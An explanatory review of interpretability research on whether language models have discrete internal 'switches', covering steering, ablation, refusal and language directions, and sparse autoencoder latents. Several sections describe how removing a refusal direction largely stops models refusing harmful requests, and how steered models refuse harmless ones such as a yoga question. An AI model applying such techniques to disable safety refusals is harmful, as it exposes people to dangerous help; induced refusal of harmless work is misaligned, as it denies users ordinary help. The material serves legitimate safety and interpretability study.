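# Discrete internal switches in language models: how they are sought and what the evidence shows

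## What would count as a switch inside a language model

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have modes, which are ways of behaving that last over a stretch of output, such as answering in English or in Chinese, complying or refusing, and speaking as an assistant or as some other character. Models often change modes abruptly, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, look for the internal setting responsible. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) changed the activation of a single neuron in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and the model answered all twelve English prompts in Chinese. It did so even when the prompt told it to answer only in English. Whether such a neuron counts as a switch depends on the definition, and a sudden change in the text is not enough.

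### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers (Qwen3-4B has 36). Training adjusts the model's weights, the real numbers that determine what each layer computes. The developers' *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 4 billion weights for Qwen3-4B.

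Much interpretability work follows the description of this process that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. Every layer reads this running vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running vector is the residual stream, and after n layers it is simply a sum:

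r = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

where e is the starting vector and each o is what one layer added. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer writes something that cancels it, so an early layer can leave a mark that much later layers act on.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The feed-forward part handles each token separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. Liu's push amounted to adding a chosen multiple of one neuron's fixed vector.

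An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in this space. Researchers often use two interventions. In steering, they add a scaled direction to the activations while the model runs, turning an activation v into v + m·d, where d is the direction and m sets the size, or dose. In ablation, they remove a component of the model, or the activation's extent along a direction, and check what stops working.

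### Features as directions, and too many of them

Steering rests on a conjecture called the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input or of the planned output that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French", and the hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split it into two claims. The claim of linear representation is that an activation is a weighted sum

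f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text and aᵢ is its direction. The claim of linear accessibility is that a second vector bᵢ, a probe, recovers the strength of feature i from the activation by a dot product: bᵢ·f ≈ zᵢ. If the first claim holds for a feature, adding its direction changes that feature and no other term in the sum. If the second holds, a later layer can pick the feature out in one step.

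The linear representation hypothesis has to be tested case by case. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, and results depend heavily on how a researcher defines the feature. In one case the survey describes, linear probes on a model trained on Othello games told black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but told "my" pieces from "yours" with 99% accuracy. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms of whose pieces they were rather than their color. Results also vary between models. In *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026), steering along a language direction turned English answers into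 Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts in three models, but failed in the other sixteen.

There is also a problem of room. A space with d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model of language presumably needs many more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed small trained networks getting round the limit by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition: more features than dimensions. The price is interference. A probe for feature i that is scaled to respond correctly to its own feature returns

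bᵢ·f = zᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

and the added sum is noise from whatever else is present. The noise stays small when few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m features are active, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear probes to read all of them to a given accuracy. With k held constant, squaring the number of features therefore only doubles the dimensions this construction needs. They also proved that linear reading cannot do much better than that, whereas a non-linear method needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* were very simple, and its authors called it very unclear which of their findings generalise to real ones.

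Superposition makes switches harder to find because feature directions overlap, so changing one feature also disturbs others. Superposition is also the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. However, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perfectly separate directions also produce such neurons if they don't line up with the neurons. In either case, a neuron that changes the answer's language may also do other things.

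### Four tests

A switch in the strict sense is an internal setting that causes a language model to operate in a particular mode. It has distinct states, changes abruptly between them, and holds its state. Changing it leaves the model's other abilities intact.

**Causation.** Setting the switch must produce the mode, and removing it must prevent the mode. This rules out features that only correlate with the mode. A probe may identify French from an activation without error even though no later layer uses that information. Shi and colleagues therefore place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence and interventions that change behaviour near the top. Liu, Li and Wu test necessity and sufficiency separately. They ablate a set of neurons, and if the behaviour weakens, the neurons are necessary for it. They also copy the neurons' values from a prompt that triggers the behaviour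 into one that does not, and if the behaviour appears, the neurons are sufficient. Both tests are needed because a model may have several routes to the same mode. Activating a neuron may make the model write Chinese even if the model doesn't normally use that neuron to do so.

The experimenter also has to describe the mode correctly. When Liu, Li and Wu ablated about fifty neurons associated with refusal, the format of the response changed on 80% of 520 harmful requests, but the model gave harmful help on only three of the 520, each time with a disclaimer. The neurons governed how the model worded a refusal but had almost no effect on whether it refused, so the change in format alone would be misleading evidence of a refusal switch.

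To count as a switch, an internal state must jump abruptly from one value to another, with little in between, as an experimenter turns a setting up evenly. If each step along some direction makes a model's prose slightly more formal, that direction is causal and perhaps useful, but it isn't a switch because it has no distinct states.

A switch must **persist** over later tokens after the experimenter stops intervening. This is hard to check because a model reads its own output. If the first ten words of an answer are Chinese, the rest will probably be Chinese too, whether or not anything inside the network has stayed set. In Liu's experiment, the Chinese usually continued after the intervention ended, but his controls traced this to the text already written. A fair test has to compare the result with what the model does when given the same opening text without the intervention.

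**Selectivity.** Flipping the switch must leave the model's other abilities intact. Steering too strongly can reduce a model to repeating a few Chinese characters, which a program that counts Chinese characters would score as a complete success. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) therefore measures both repetition and the share of output in the target language, and accepts only steering strengths that keep repetition low and that share high. Removing neurons can also be selective. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), ablating the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B that respond most to Chinese raised the model's surprisal by 10.7 nats per token on a Chinese sentence and 0.5 nats on an English one. The probability it gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of roughly 44,000 in Chinese and 1.6 in English. The gap is large, though it comes from only one pair of sentences.

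Other interventions prove less selective when researchers test related abilities. Liu, Li and Wu ablated twenty neurons in Qwen3.5-2B, which reduced the rate at which the model gave in to user pushback over several turns from 36.7% to zero on thirty questions. The ablation also made the model less likely to correct a false statement in a single exchange. The neurons seem to contribute to second-guessing in general, and giving in was one result of it.

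### Three things that "discrete" can describe

The output of a language model is discrete by construction. The model's last step turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, and under a common setting called greedy decoding, it then picks the most likely token. Suppose only two first tokens are possible, one opening an English answer and the other a Chinese answer. The answer begins in English if the Chinese token has a probability of 0.49, and in Chinese if it has a probability of 0.51. The later tokens will mostly keep to the language of the first, so a change of 0.02 in probability can produce an answer that shares no words with the original.

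Part of the jump is an artefact of the decoding. If the model draws its tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the same push raises the number of Chinese openings in a hundred runs from about 49 to about 51, too small a change to call a switch. Refusal has the same structure. Liu, Li and Wu average the scores of tokens that tend to open a refusal ("I", "Sorry") and subtract the average for tokens that open a compliant answer ("Sure", "Here"). For 94 to 100% of harmful prompts across three model families, the sign of the difference correctly predicted whether the model refused. The difference itself can take any value and varies smoothly with the final activation.

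Probabilities can also rise steeply without a jump in the quantity that determines them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's behaviour follows the log-odds of one concept against its alternative, passed through the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the log-odds climb evenly from −4 to 4, the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.98, and most of that rise happens in the middle half of the climb. The behaviour can therefore appear to change abruptly even though the log-odds change steadily.

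For the internal state to be discrete, the activations should also gather in separate regions, called basins, and the later layers should draw points within each basin together so that small disturbances die out. There is some evidence for basins. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), activations from English, Chinese and Greek text fell into three separate regions. A steep curve of behaviour against dose could come from basins or from a smooth quantity passed through a sigmoid, so evidence that distinguishes them has to come from inside the network.

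"Discrete" can also describe the list of possible settings. Some linguists hold that a short list of parameters, each with two or so values, defines the grammar of any human language. One parameter might determine whether verbs come before or after their objects. This kind of claim is about how many settings there are and whether together they determine the system, which is logically independent of whether the system has basins. A network could have a sharply bounded region for every language it knows, and thousands of other such regions, without having a short list of settings that determines the rest of its behaviour.

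### Fixed in training, or chosen for each prompt

Training sets a language model's weights, which in ordinary use then stay the same for every prompt. The network computes its activations afresh each time. The language of an answer is normally set in the activations, since the same weights produce English for one user and Chinese for the next. Training determines which languages are available and which cues select among them.

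Researchers draw the same line between in-weights learning, which changes the weights, and in-context learning, in which the model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues put examples of a persona's answers into the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model took on personas that its training normally suppresses within 128 examples, with no weight changed. They express the model's resulting belief in a concept c, given a prompt x, as a sum:

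log-odds of c given x = log prior odds of c + log-likelihood ratio of x

On this account, examples change the likelihood term and steering changes the prior term, so steering the activations can replace some number of examples. Both work on concepts the model acquired in training.

The vector that a single neuron adds to the residual stream consists of weights and stays the same in use, but the amount it adds depends on the prompt and changes from token to token. Setting those weights to zero, as Liu, Li and Wu do, affects every later prompt, while steering affects only the current run. In the linguists' account, a child sets a parameter of grammar once and it governs every sentence afterwards, so its counterpart in a language model would have to be in the weights. A neuron that makes the model give one answer in Chinese is more like a bilingual speaker's choice of language for a conversation.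 Even if such a neuron passed all four tests, that would not show that training had given the model anything like a grammar's list of parameters.

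## Directions found by contrasting two behaviours

Difference-in-means is the simplest way to look for the internal setting behind a mode. Researchers record a model's activations while it is in the mode and while it is not, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a candidate direction, which they can test by steering and ablation.

### The method step by step

The researcher first writes two sets of prompts that differ in one property and match in everything else, such as the same sentences in English and in French. The model processes all of them, and the researcher records the activation at one layer and one token, often the last token before the answer begins. If μ⁺ is the mean activation of the French set and μ⁻ that of the English set, the candidate direction is

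d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Steering then changes an activation v to v + m·d, so m = 1 moves it by the average difference between the two sets. Some researchers first rescale d to length 1, so values of m from different papers often aren't comparable. Each layer and token position gives its own candidate direction, and researchers commonly choose among them by testing them on held-out prompts.

Suppose a model's activations had only two dimensions, that translating a sentence into French moved its activation by (4, 0), and that changing its topic moved it along (1, 1). Three English sentences on different topics might then have activations (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and their French translations (4, 0), (6, 2) and (8, 4). The English mean is (2, 2) and the French mean is (6, 2), so the difference d is (4, 0). Adding d to the second English sentence's activation gives (6, 2), the activation of its French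 translation.

The topic cancels out because both sets cover the same topics. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) states that taking the difference cancels whatever the pair shares. Comparing the first English sentence with the third French one, which differ in topic, would have given (8, 4), the French step plus four units of topic. Steering with that vector would change the topic along with the language.

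### Reading a property off is not the same as changing it

Researchers often train a linear probe by logistic regression, which adjusts the coefficients of the probe's weighted sum to separate the two sets as well as possible. These coefficients also form a direction, but it usually differs from the difference in means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the probe being fitted to every activation and trained only to classify, while the difference in means depends only on the centres of the two sets.

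In the two-dimensional example, the best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which gives 0 for every English sentence and 4 for every French one. The difference in means is a worse classifier because it uses only the first number, which is 4 for both the third English sentence and the first French one, but it is a better direction for steering. Moving the second English sentence along the probe's direction by adding (2, −2) gives (4, 0). The probe classifies this as French, but it is the translation of the first English sentence. The step (2, −2) equals the full French step minus two units of topic, so it changes both language and topic.

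Experiments on true and false statements show a similar split between accuracy and causal influence. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression was among the most accurate probes, and the difference in means reached reasonable accuracy. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found the two about equally accurate, but the difference in means had more causal influence on the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) varied a technical setting of a logistic-regression probe for truth. The probe's accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the features it relied on changed with the setting, so high accuracy wasn't enough to identify the features that the model itself uses.

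An accurate probe may read information that later layers ignore. It may also detect something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. A sufficiently flexible probe can also fit noise in activations that don't contain the property. To check for memorisation, researchers assign random labels to words and see whether the probe learns those too, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. To find out whether the model relies on the information, they ablate the direction.

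### The refusal direction

Refusal is the best-known behaviour that researchers have controlled by both removing and adding a direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and whose addition made it refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, one model with the direction added declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

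This is strong evidence of causation across five model families, but weaker evidence of a switch. Arditi and colleagues steered at every token, so the experiment couldn't show whether the refusing state would persist by itself. They also added the direction at only one strength, which can't show whether refusal has distinct internal states. Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of ability. However, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, which suggests that the direction carries something besides refusal.

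Arditi and colleagues chose each direction from many candidates for its effect on refusal, then confirmed the effect on separate prompts. This shows that one direction is enough to control refusal, but the word "single" in the paper's title shouldn't be taken to mean that no other direction would work.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for others. Instead of averaging activations, they used an optimisation procedure to search for directions by their effect on refusal. They found whole regions of them, in the shape of cones. A cone with N dimensions contains every direction of the form

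r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the b's are mutually perpendicular and no λ is negative. With two dimensions this is the wedge between two perpendicular arrows, and with three it resembles the corner of a room. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The effect weakened for more of the sampled directions as dimensions were added, and it weakened faster in smaller models.

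A single mechanism could produce a cone of effective directions, so finding a cone isn't enough to show that there are several mechanisms. Suppose later layers computed one refusal score by adding the first two numbers of the activation. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding either one to the activation would raise the score by 1, and adding any direction between them would also raise it.

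Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. They measured the cosine similarity between the activations and a direction, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Removing one refusal direction also reduced the similarity of later layers' activations to a second, perpendicular direction, because the layers in between mix the two. They then searched for pairs in which removing either direction left the similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions, and in Gemma 2 2B removing more of them together had a larger effect. This is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cone is. However, the researchers optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

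### Harmfulness and refusal

The original contrast between harmful and harmless requests also does not separate harmfulness from refusal, because the model refuses the harmful requests. The difference in means between the two sets may capture either property or a mixture.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They examined activations in three chat models at two tokens, the last token of the user's request and the last of the fixed markers that the chat software adds after it. At the first token, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, regardless of how the model responded, and at the second they grouped mainly by whether the model refused. The difference in means at each position gave a harmfulness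 direction and a refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. At the best layer of Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%, though the harmfulness direction was much weaker in the other two models. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers took a harmless request, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction moved the answer towards "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

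In this test the two directions have opposite effects, which is hard to explain if they encode the same thing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mostly carries surface signals of refusing, and that a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. The yoga answer looks like an example. The harmfulness reading also detected 75% of the harmful requests whose clever wording had led Qwen2 to comply. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen for unsafe content, detected 17.8%.

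### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request is incomplete, needs an ability the model lacks, or treats the model as a person with a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals over missing information or abilities formed another.

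Steering with these distinct directions had nearly the same effect on refusal rates. Joad and colleagues used a balanced set of 200 prompts on which the unsteered models refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Gemma refused at least 92% of both when steered with any of the 11 directions at full strength. The wording differed between directions. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced refusals that stressed that it isn't human, and the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

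Part of this agreement is a ceiling effect, since directions that all push refusal close to 100% can't produce very different refusal rates. But even with weaker steering, refusals of harmless requests rose along with refusals of harmful ones. There were exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete requests, which barely changed refusal in Qwen-7B-Chat.

Distinct directions can share an effect if they overlap. If 11 vectors of length 1 all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, each has a similarity of about 0.74 with their average, so steering along any of them also moves the activation substantially along the average. Ablation results are consistent with this. The effect of removing a direction computed from one category mostly transferred poorly to a mixed set of refusals, but removing one computed from all 11 categories weakened refusal broadly. The models seem to have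 a shared refusal component, plus others that depend on the reason for refusing. Steering towards refusal strengthens the shared component whether or not the request should be refused.

### The language axis

Language offers a cleaner test than refusal, because translated sentences already match in meaning and the output is easy to score. *Steering the Language Axis* used 20,000 translated sentence pairs for each pair of languages. At each layer, it chose a direction using principal component analysis rather than a difference in means. This analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and the paper kept the one that best separated the two languages. It measured steering strength in units of the average distance between the languages along that direction.

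Each layer had an axis chosen to tell the languages apart, but steering along it worked only at some layers. In Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, steering at the early layers or layer 12 did not readily switch the output from English to Chinese, but steering at layers 17 to 23 did. At layer 17 with a dose of 3, Chinese characters made up 94.9% of the output, with little repetition. The last layer was even more sensitive, but steering there tended to produce repetitive text. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect. At layer 18, a dose of 5 along the language axis gave 99.4% Chinese characters, while a random push of the same size gave 2.7%.

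The effective layers also varied with the languages and the direction of the switch. Switching from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, while Spanish to English worked best at layers 12 to 17. Llama-3.2-1B had no comparable obstacle in its middle layers. The paper suggests that Qwen turns from language-neutral meaning to the form of a particular language at layer 12, but the experiments don't test this hypothesis directly.

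Ablation showed a similar gap between where the axis can be read and where the model uses it. On Chinese prompts, removing the axis from Qwen's early or middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at its usual 89%. Removing it at the last layer cut the share to 17.6%, and the model mostly answered in English. Spanish was harder to remove, which suggests the model represents it in more than one way. A language axis can therefore be enough to change the language of an answer, even if it isn't the only thing that maintains that language.

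Steering can change a model's output language without changing what the model is doing. In one example, Llama refused a harmful request in Spanish, then refused it in English when the language axis was pushed towards English. The paper infers that language and safety behaviour are separate in general, but one example is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

### Behavioural mode axes

Researchers have applied the same contrast to ways of acting that are harder to score than language. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, such as organisation, financial risk-taking and yielding to pressure. Each scenario offers two reasonable courses of action. In one scenario, six bags of groceries stand on the kitchen counter and floor, and the model can sort them now or leave them and take things out as needed. The researchers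 take the difference between the average activations for the two courses of action and call it a behavioural mode axis.

The axes were tested on new scenarios in seven models, and a result counted only if nearly all the answers remained readable. Averaged over models and patterns, the unsteered models chose the targeted option 21.3% of the time. Steering towards it raised the figure to 82.7%, and steering away lowered it to 9.6%. Axes built from scenarios about what the model itself would do also worked when it gave advice or carried out a task, which makes it less likely that they encode only particular wording. The models had only two options to choose from, so the change in their answers can't show whether the underlying state is discrete.

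The strength of control again depended on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, control was strongest around layers 8 to 12 of 32 and fell sharply after layer 14. The best layers were about a quarter of the way through the Llama models and roughly 40% to 50% of the way through the Qwen and Gemma models.

The most informative comparison was between two versions of the axis, one built from written-out reasoning about why each option was attractive and the other from the final answers alone. In the grocery scenario, both versions led Llama to leave the bags packed. It explained that this was more spontaneous and flexible when steered with the reasoning-based version, but said it was "not really in the mood" to unpack when steered with the answer-based one. Liu and colleagues call this trait drift, meaning that the model makes the intended choice but expresses a different disposition. An experiment that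 counted only choices would have scored both versions as successes, although their average cosine similarity was only 0.37.

### Which behaviours can be steered

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using a difference in means at one layer. GPT-4.1 scored how well each answer showed the target behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100. As a baseline, they told Llama in the prompt what character to adopt.

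| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate or a doctor | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen dispositions the model already has but is poor at supplying the knowledge needed to portray a specific identity. The model clearly has this knowledge, since prompting brings it out. A likely explanation is that a convincing portrayal of Marie Curie requires different facts for each question, while steering adds the same vector every time.

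The table's ranking is less certain than it looks. When the researchers varied the steering strength, archetypes and simple style cues reached the highest peak scores, and personality traits peaked lower. Public figures came last in both comparisons, so that result is the most certain. The researchers also steered one model, and only at layer 15. Liu and colleagues found that control of Llama-3.1-8B fell sharply after layer 14, so steering at another layer might have given different scores.

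Even when steering succeeded, it made answers less relevant and less coherent. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance to the question, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that received prompts. Coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. Many of the steered answers expressed the trait but no longer addressed the user's question. This is evidence against selectivity, although the damage depends on the strength of the steering.

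### Unreliability from one prompt to the next

A direction that works on average may have little effect on a particular prompt, or may shift the output the wrong way. Bas and Novak report that Tan and colleagues (2024) found many behaviours hard to steer at every layer and strength. For some concepts, the steering vector had the opposite of its intended effect, and on individual prompts, much of the apparent success came from spurious biases. Other evaluations that Bas and Novak cite found steering less effective under stricter measurement than earlier papers reported, and often easier in one direction than in the other.

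Averaging can produce this unevenness. In the earlier example, the same step turned every English sentence into French. Suppose instead that three prompts need steps of 8, 6 and −2 along some direction. The mean step is 4, which is too small for the first two prompts and has the wrong sign for the third.

It is also hard to predict which directions will work. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found essentially no correlation (r = −0.045) between how much the positive and negative examples differed and how well steering worked. With more examples, the raw differences shrank, but the vectors steered better and still worked when applied more strongly. A larger sample gives a more accurate average, but steering still applies that one average to prompts that may need different changes.

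## Sparse autoencoder features as candidate switches

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns thousands of directions from a language model's activations without labels. Researchers therefore don't have to guess which differences to look for, as they do when they contrast two behaviours. Each direction is fixed and belongs to a latent, whose strength changes from token to token. Most latents are at zero on most tokens and become active only in particular contexts, so they look like switches. Researchers have proposed that some latents control how a model describes itself, which persona it adopts, and whether it recognises famous names.

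### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in one activation x. Its encoder computes a list z of latent strengths, and its decoder uses them to build x̂, an approximation of x:

z = σ(xE + b)

x̂ = zD + b′

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and b′ are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets small values to zero. The list z is much longer than x. For example, some SAEs for Gemma 2 9B have about 131,000 latents at a single layer. The decoder multiplies each latent's strength by one row of D, which is the latent's direction, and adds up the results. This is the weighted sum described by the linear representation hypothesis, and each column of E acts as a probe for one term in it.

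Training adjusts both parts to minimise a loss, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second, ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero latents, and λ is the penalty for each. An extra latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ, which discourages the SAE from spreading every activation over thousands of latents. In the sparsest SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen used, about 11 of the 131,000 latents were active on a typical token.

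SAEs differ mainly in σ. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold θ, and σ(v) equals v if v is at least θ and zero otherwise. With a threshold of 2, an encoder value of 1.9 gives a strength of 0, 2.1 gives 2.1, and 6 gives 6. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it fixes the number of active latents and needs no sparsity penalty. Whether a latent is active then depends on the values of the other latents. With k = 2, a latent with a value of 3 is active when the two largest other values are 1 and 2, but is set to zero when they are 4 and 5.

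### Why a latent looks like a switch

A JumpReLU latent is zero until its encoder value exceeds a threshold θ, then jumps to that value. This jump happens in the SAE, not in the language model. If θ is 2, nearly identical model activations can produce encoder values of 1.9 and 2.1, which turn the latent off in one case and on in the other. The model's later layers receive the activations, not the latent's strength, so the threshold is not evidence that the model has two distinct internal states. The latent's strength also varies above the threshold. At 6, the latent contributes almost three times as much of its direction to the SAE's reconstruction as it does at 2.1.

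In a 2025 Google DeepMind report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs contain latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens and often have no clear interpretation. They point out that the sparsity penalty depends only on how often latents are active on average, so two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens receive the same total penalty as one active on 19% and another on 1%. Adding a penalty on the square of each latent's frequency removed most of the frequent latents but made reconstruction slightly worse.

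The threshold also drops out when researchers steer. One common method is clamping, which fixes a latent's strength at a chosen value α, runs the decoder, and adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, x − x̂. If the latent's natural strength is z and its direction is d, the new activation is

x̂ + (α − z)d + (x − x̂) = x + (α − z)d

The reconstruction cancels out, so clamping a latent is ordinary steering along its decoder direction d, by an amount that depends on how active the latent already was. Other researchers add the same multiple of d at every token. Both methods test a direction, as steering with a difference in means does, and any smooth or abrupt response has to come from the language model.

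### From a dictionary to a claimed switch

Researchers usually rank a dictionary's latents, label the top ones, and steer with them before claiming to have found a switch. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used this procedure to study how three small chat models talk about themselves, then tested how far its results could be trusted.

They collected answers to twenty introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and twenty practical ones about recipes and vehicle repair. On introspective prompts each model fell back on a narrow vocabulary. In Qwen3-1.7B, 81.7% of the answers contained at least one of eight words such as "consciousness" and "existence", against 0.3% of the practical answers. The researchers then scored every latent by

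s = ½[Z(A − B) + Z(A − C)]

where A is the latent's mean strength on introspective answers with this vocabulary, B its mean on introspective answers without it, and C its mean on practical answers. Z expresses each difference in standard deviations across the whole dictionary. The score is a difference in means again, computed on latents instead of raw activations. Subtracting B as well as C favours latents that go with the vocabulary over ones that merely go with introspective questions.

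A language model labels a latent by reading the texts on which the latent was most active and describing what they have in common. Researchers can check the label by having a model use it to estimate the latent's strength on new texts, then comparing the estimates with the real values. A good match shows that the label predicts when the latent is active, but not what will happen when someone steers with it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite a 2025 paper by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, which found that a latent that responds clearly to a concept rarely also produces it.

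Steering is meant to close this gap. Researchers usually steer with one latent at one typical dose and check whether the labelled behaviour changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compare this to reading a single cell of a grid. They varied the dose and compared steering with one latent to steering with several at once and with random directions.

### A second voice at another dose

In Gemma 2 2B, one highly ranked latent was labelled as covering "AI self-disclaimer" and comparisons between AI and humans. Its most typical texts resembled "As a large language model, I don't experience fascination". The researchers scaled its direction to length 1, added it at seven strengths, and collected 36 answers to three introspective prompts at each strength. For comparison, the activations at that layer had an average length of 772.

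| Dose | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers in a "we" voice | Answers flagged as broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 13.9% |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% | 0% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| +100 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | 13.9% |

At a dose of −200, the model began to speak as "we", with openings such as "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". The text was nearly as varied as normal, and 88.9% of the answers passed a stricter check for repeated phrases. The label described the texts in which the latent was active, but it missed part of what the direction does. A researcher relying on the label would have expected fewer disclaimers at this dose, but not a change of pronoun.

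Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this as their clean case of a mode switch, which they define as a response that changes course as the dose varies while the text stays coherent at the turning point. The figures fit that definition loosely. Between −200 and +200, the disclaimer rate rises with the dose or stays level, and it falls only at +400, where the text has become repetitive. The two voices also overlap, since at −200 every answer used the "we" voice and 61.1% also contained a disclaimer.

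A smooth internal quantity could account for the jump in the "we" voice from 5.6% to 86.1%, although the jump looks more like a switch between two separate internal states. In the sigmoid model proposed by Bigelow and colleagues, the log-odds of a behaviour change linearly with the steering dose. A straight line in log-odds through those two rates predicts 99.8% at a dose of −200 and less than 0.1% at +100, and the observed rates were 100% and 0%. The test is weak because the study has no doses between −100 and 0, where the change happens.

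A latent with a similar label in Qwen3-1.7B gave a messier result. On questions such as "Are you sentient?", steering lowered the disclaimer rate from 87.5% to 34.4% at a dose of +500 and to zero at +1000. At +500 the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only 12 of the 96 answers avoided repeated phrases and low variety, compared with 89 without steering. Most of the answers at that dose repeated sentences about pondering the nature of thought.

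The latent's label also depended on which answers the labellers saw. The researchers gave the four answers on which this latent was most active to two blind labellers, both instances of Claude Opus 4.7. Each described introspective self-reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers, although two of the four answers opened with one. Two labellers who saw twelve answers steered at +500 described a contemplative framing that the model applied to any topic. They could see that the framing extended to any topic only because some of the steered answers were about recipes and car engines.

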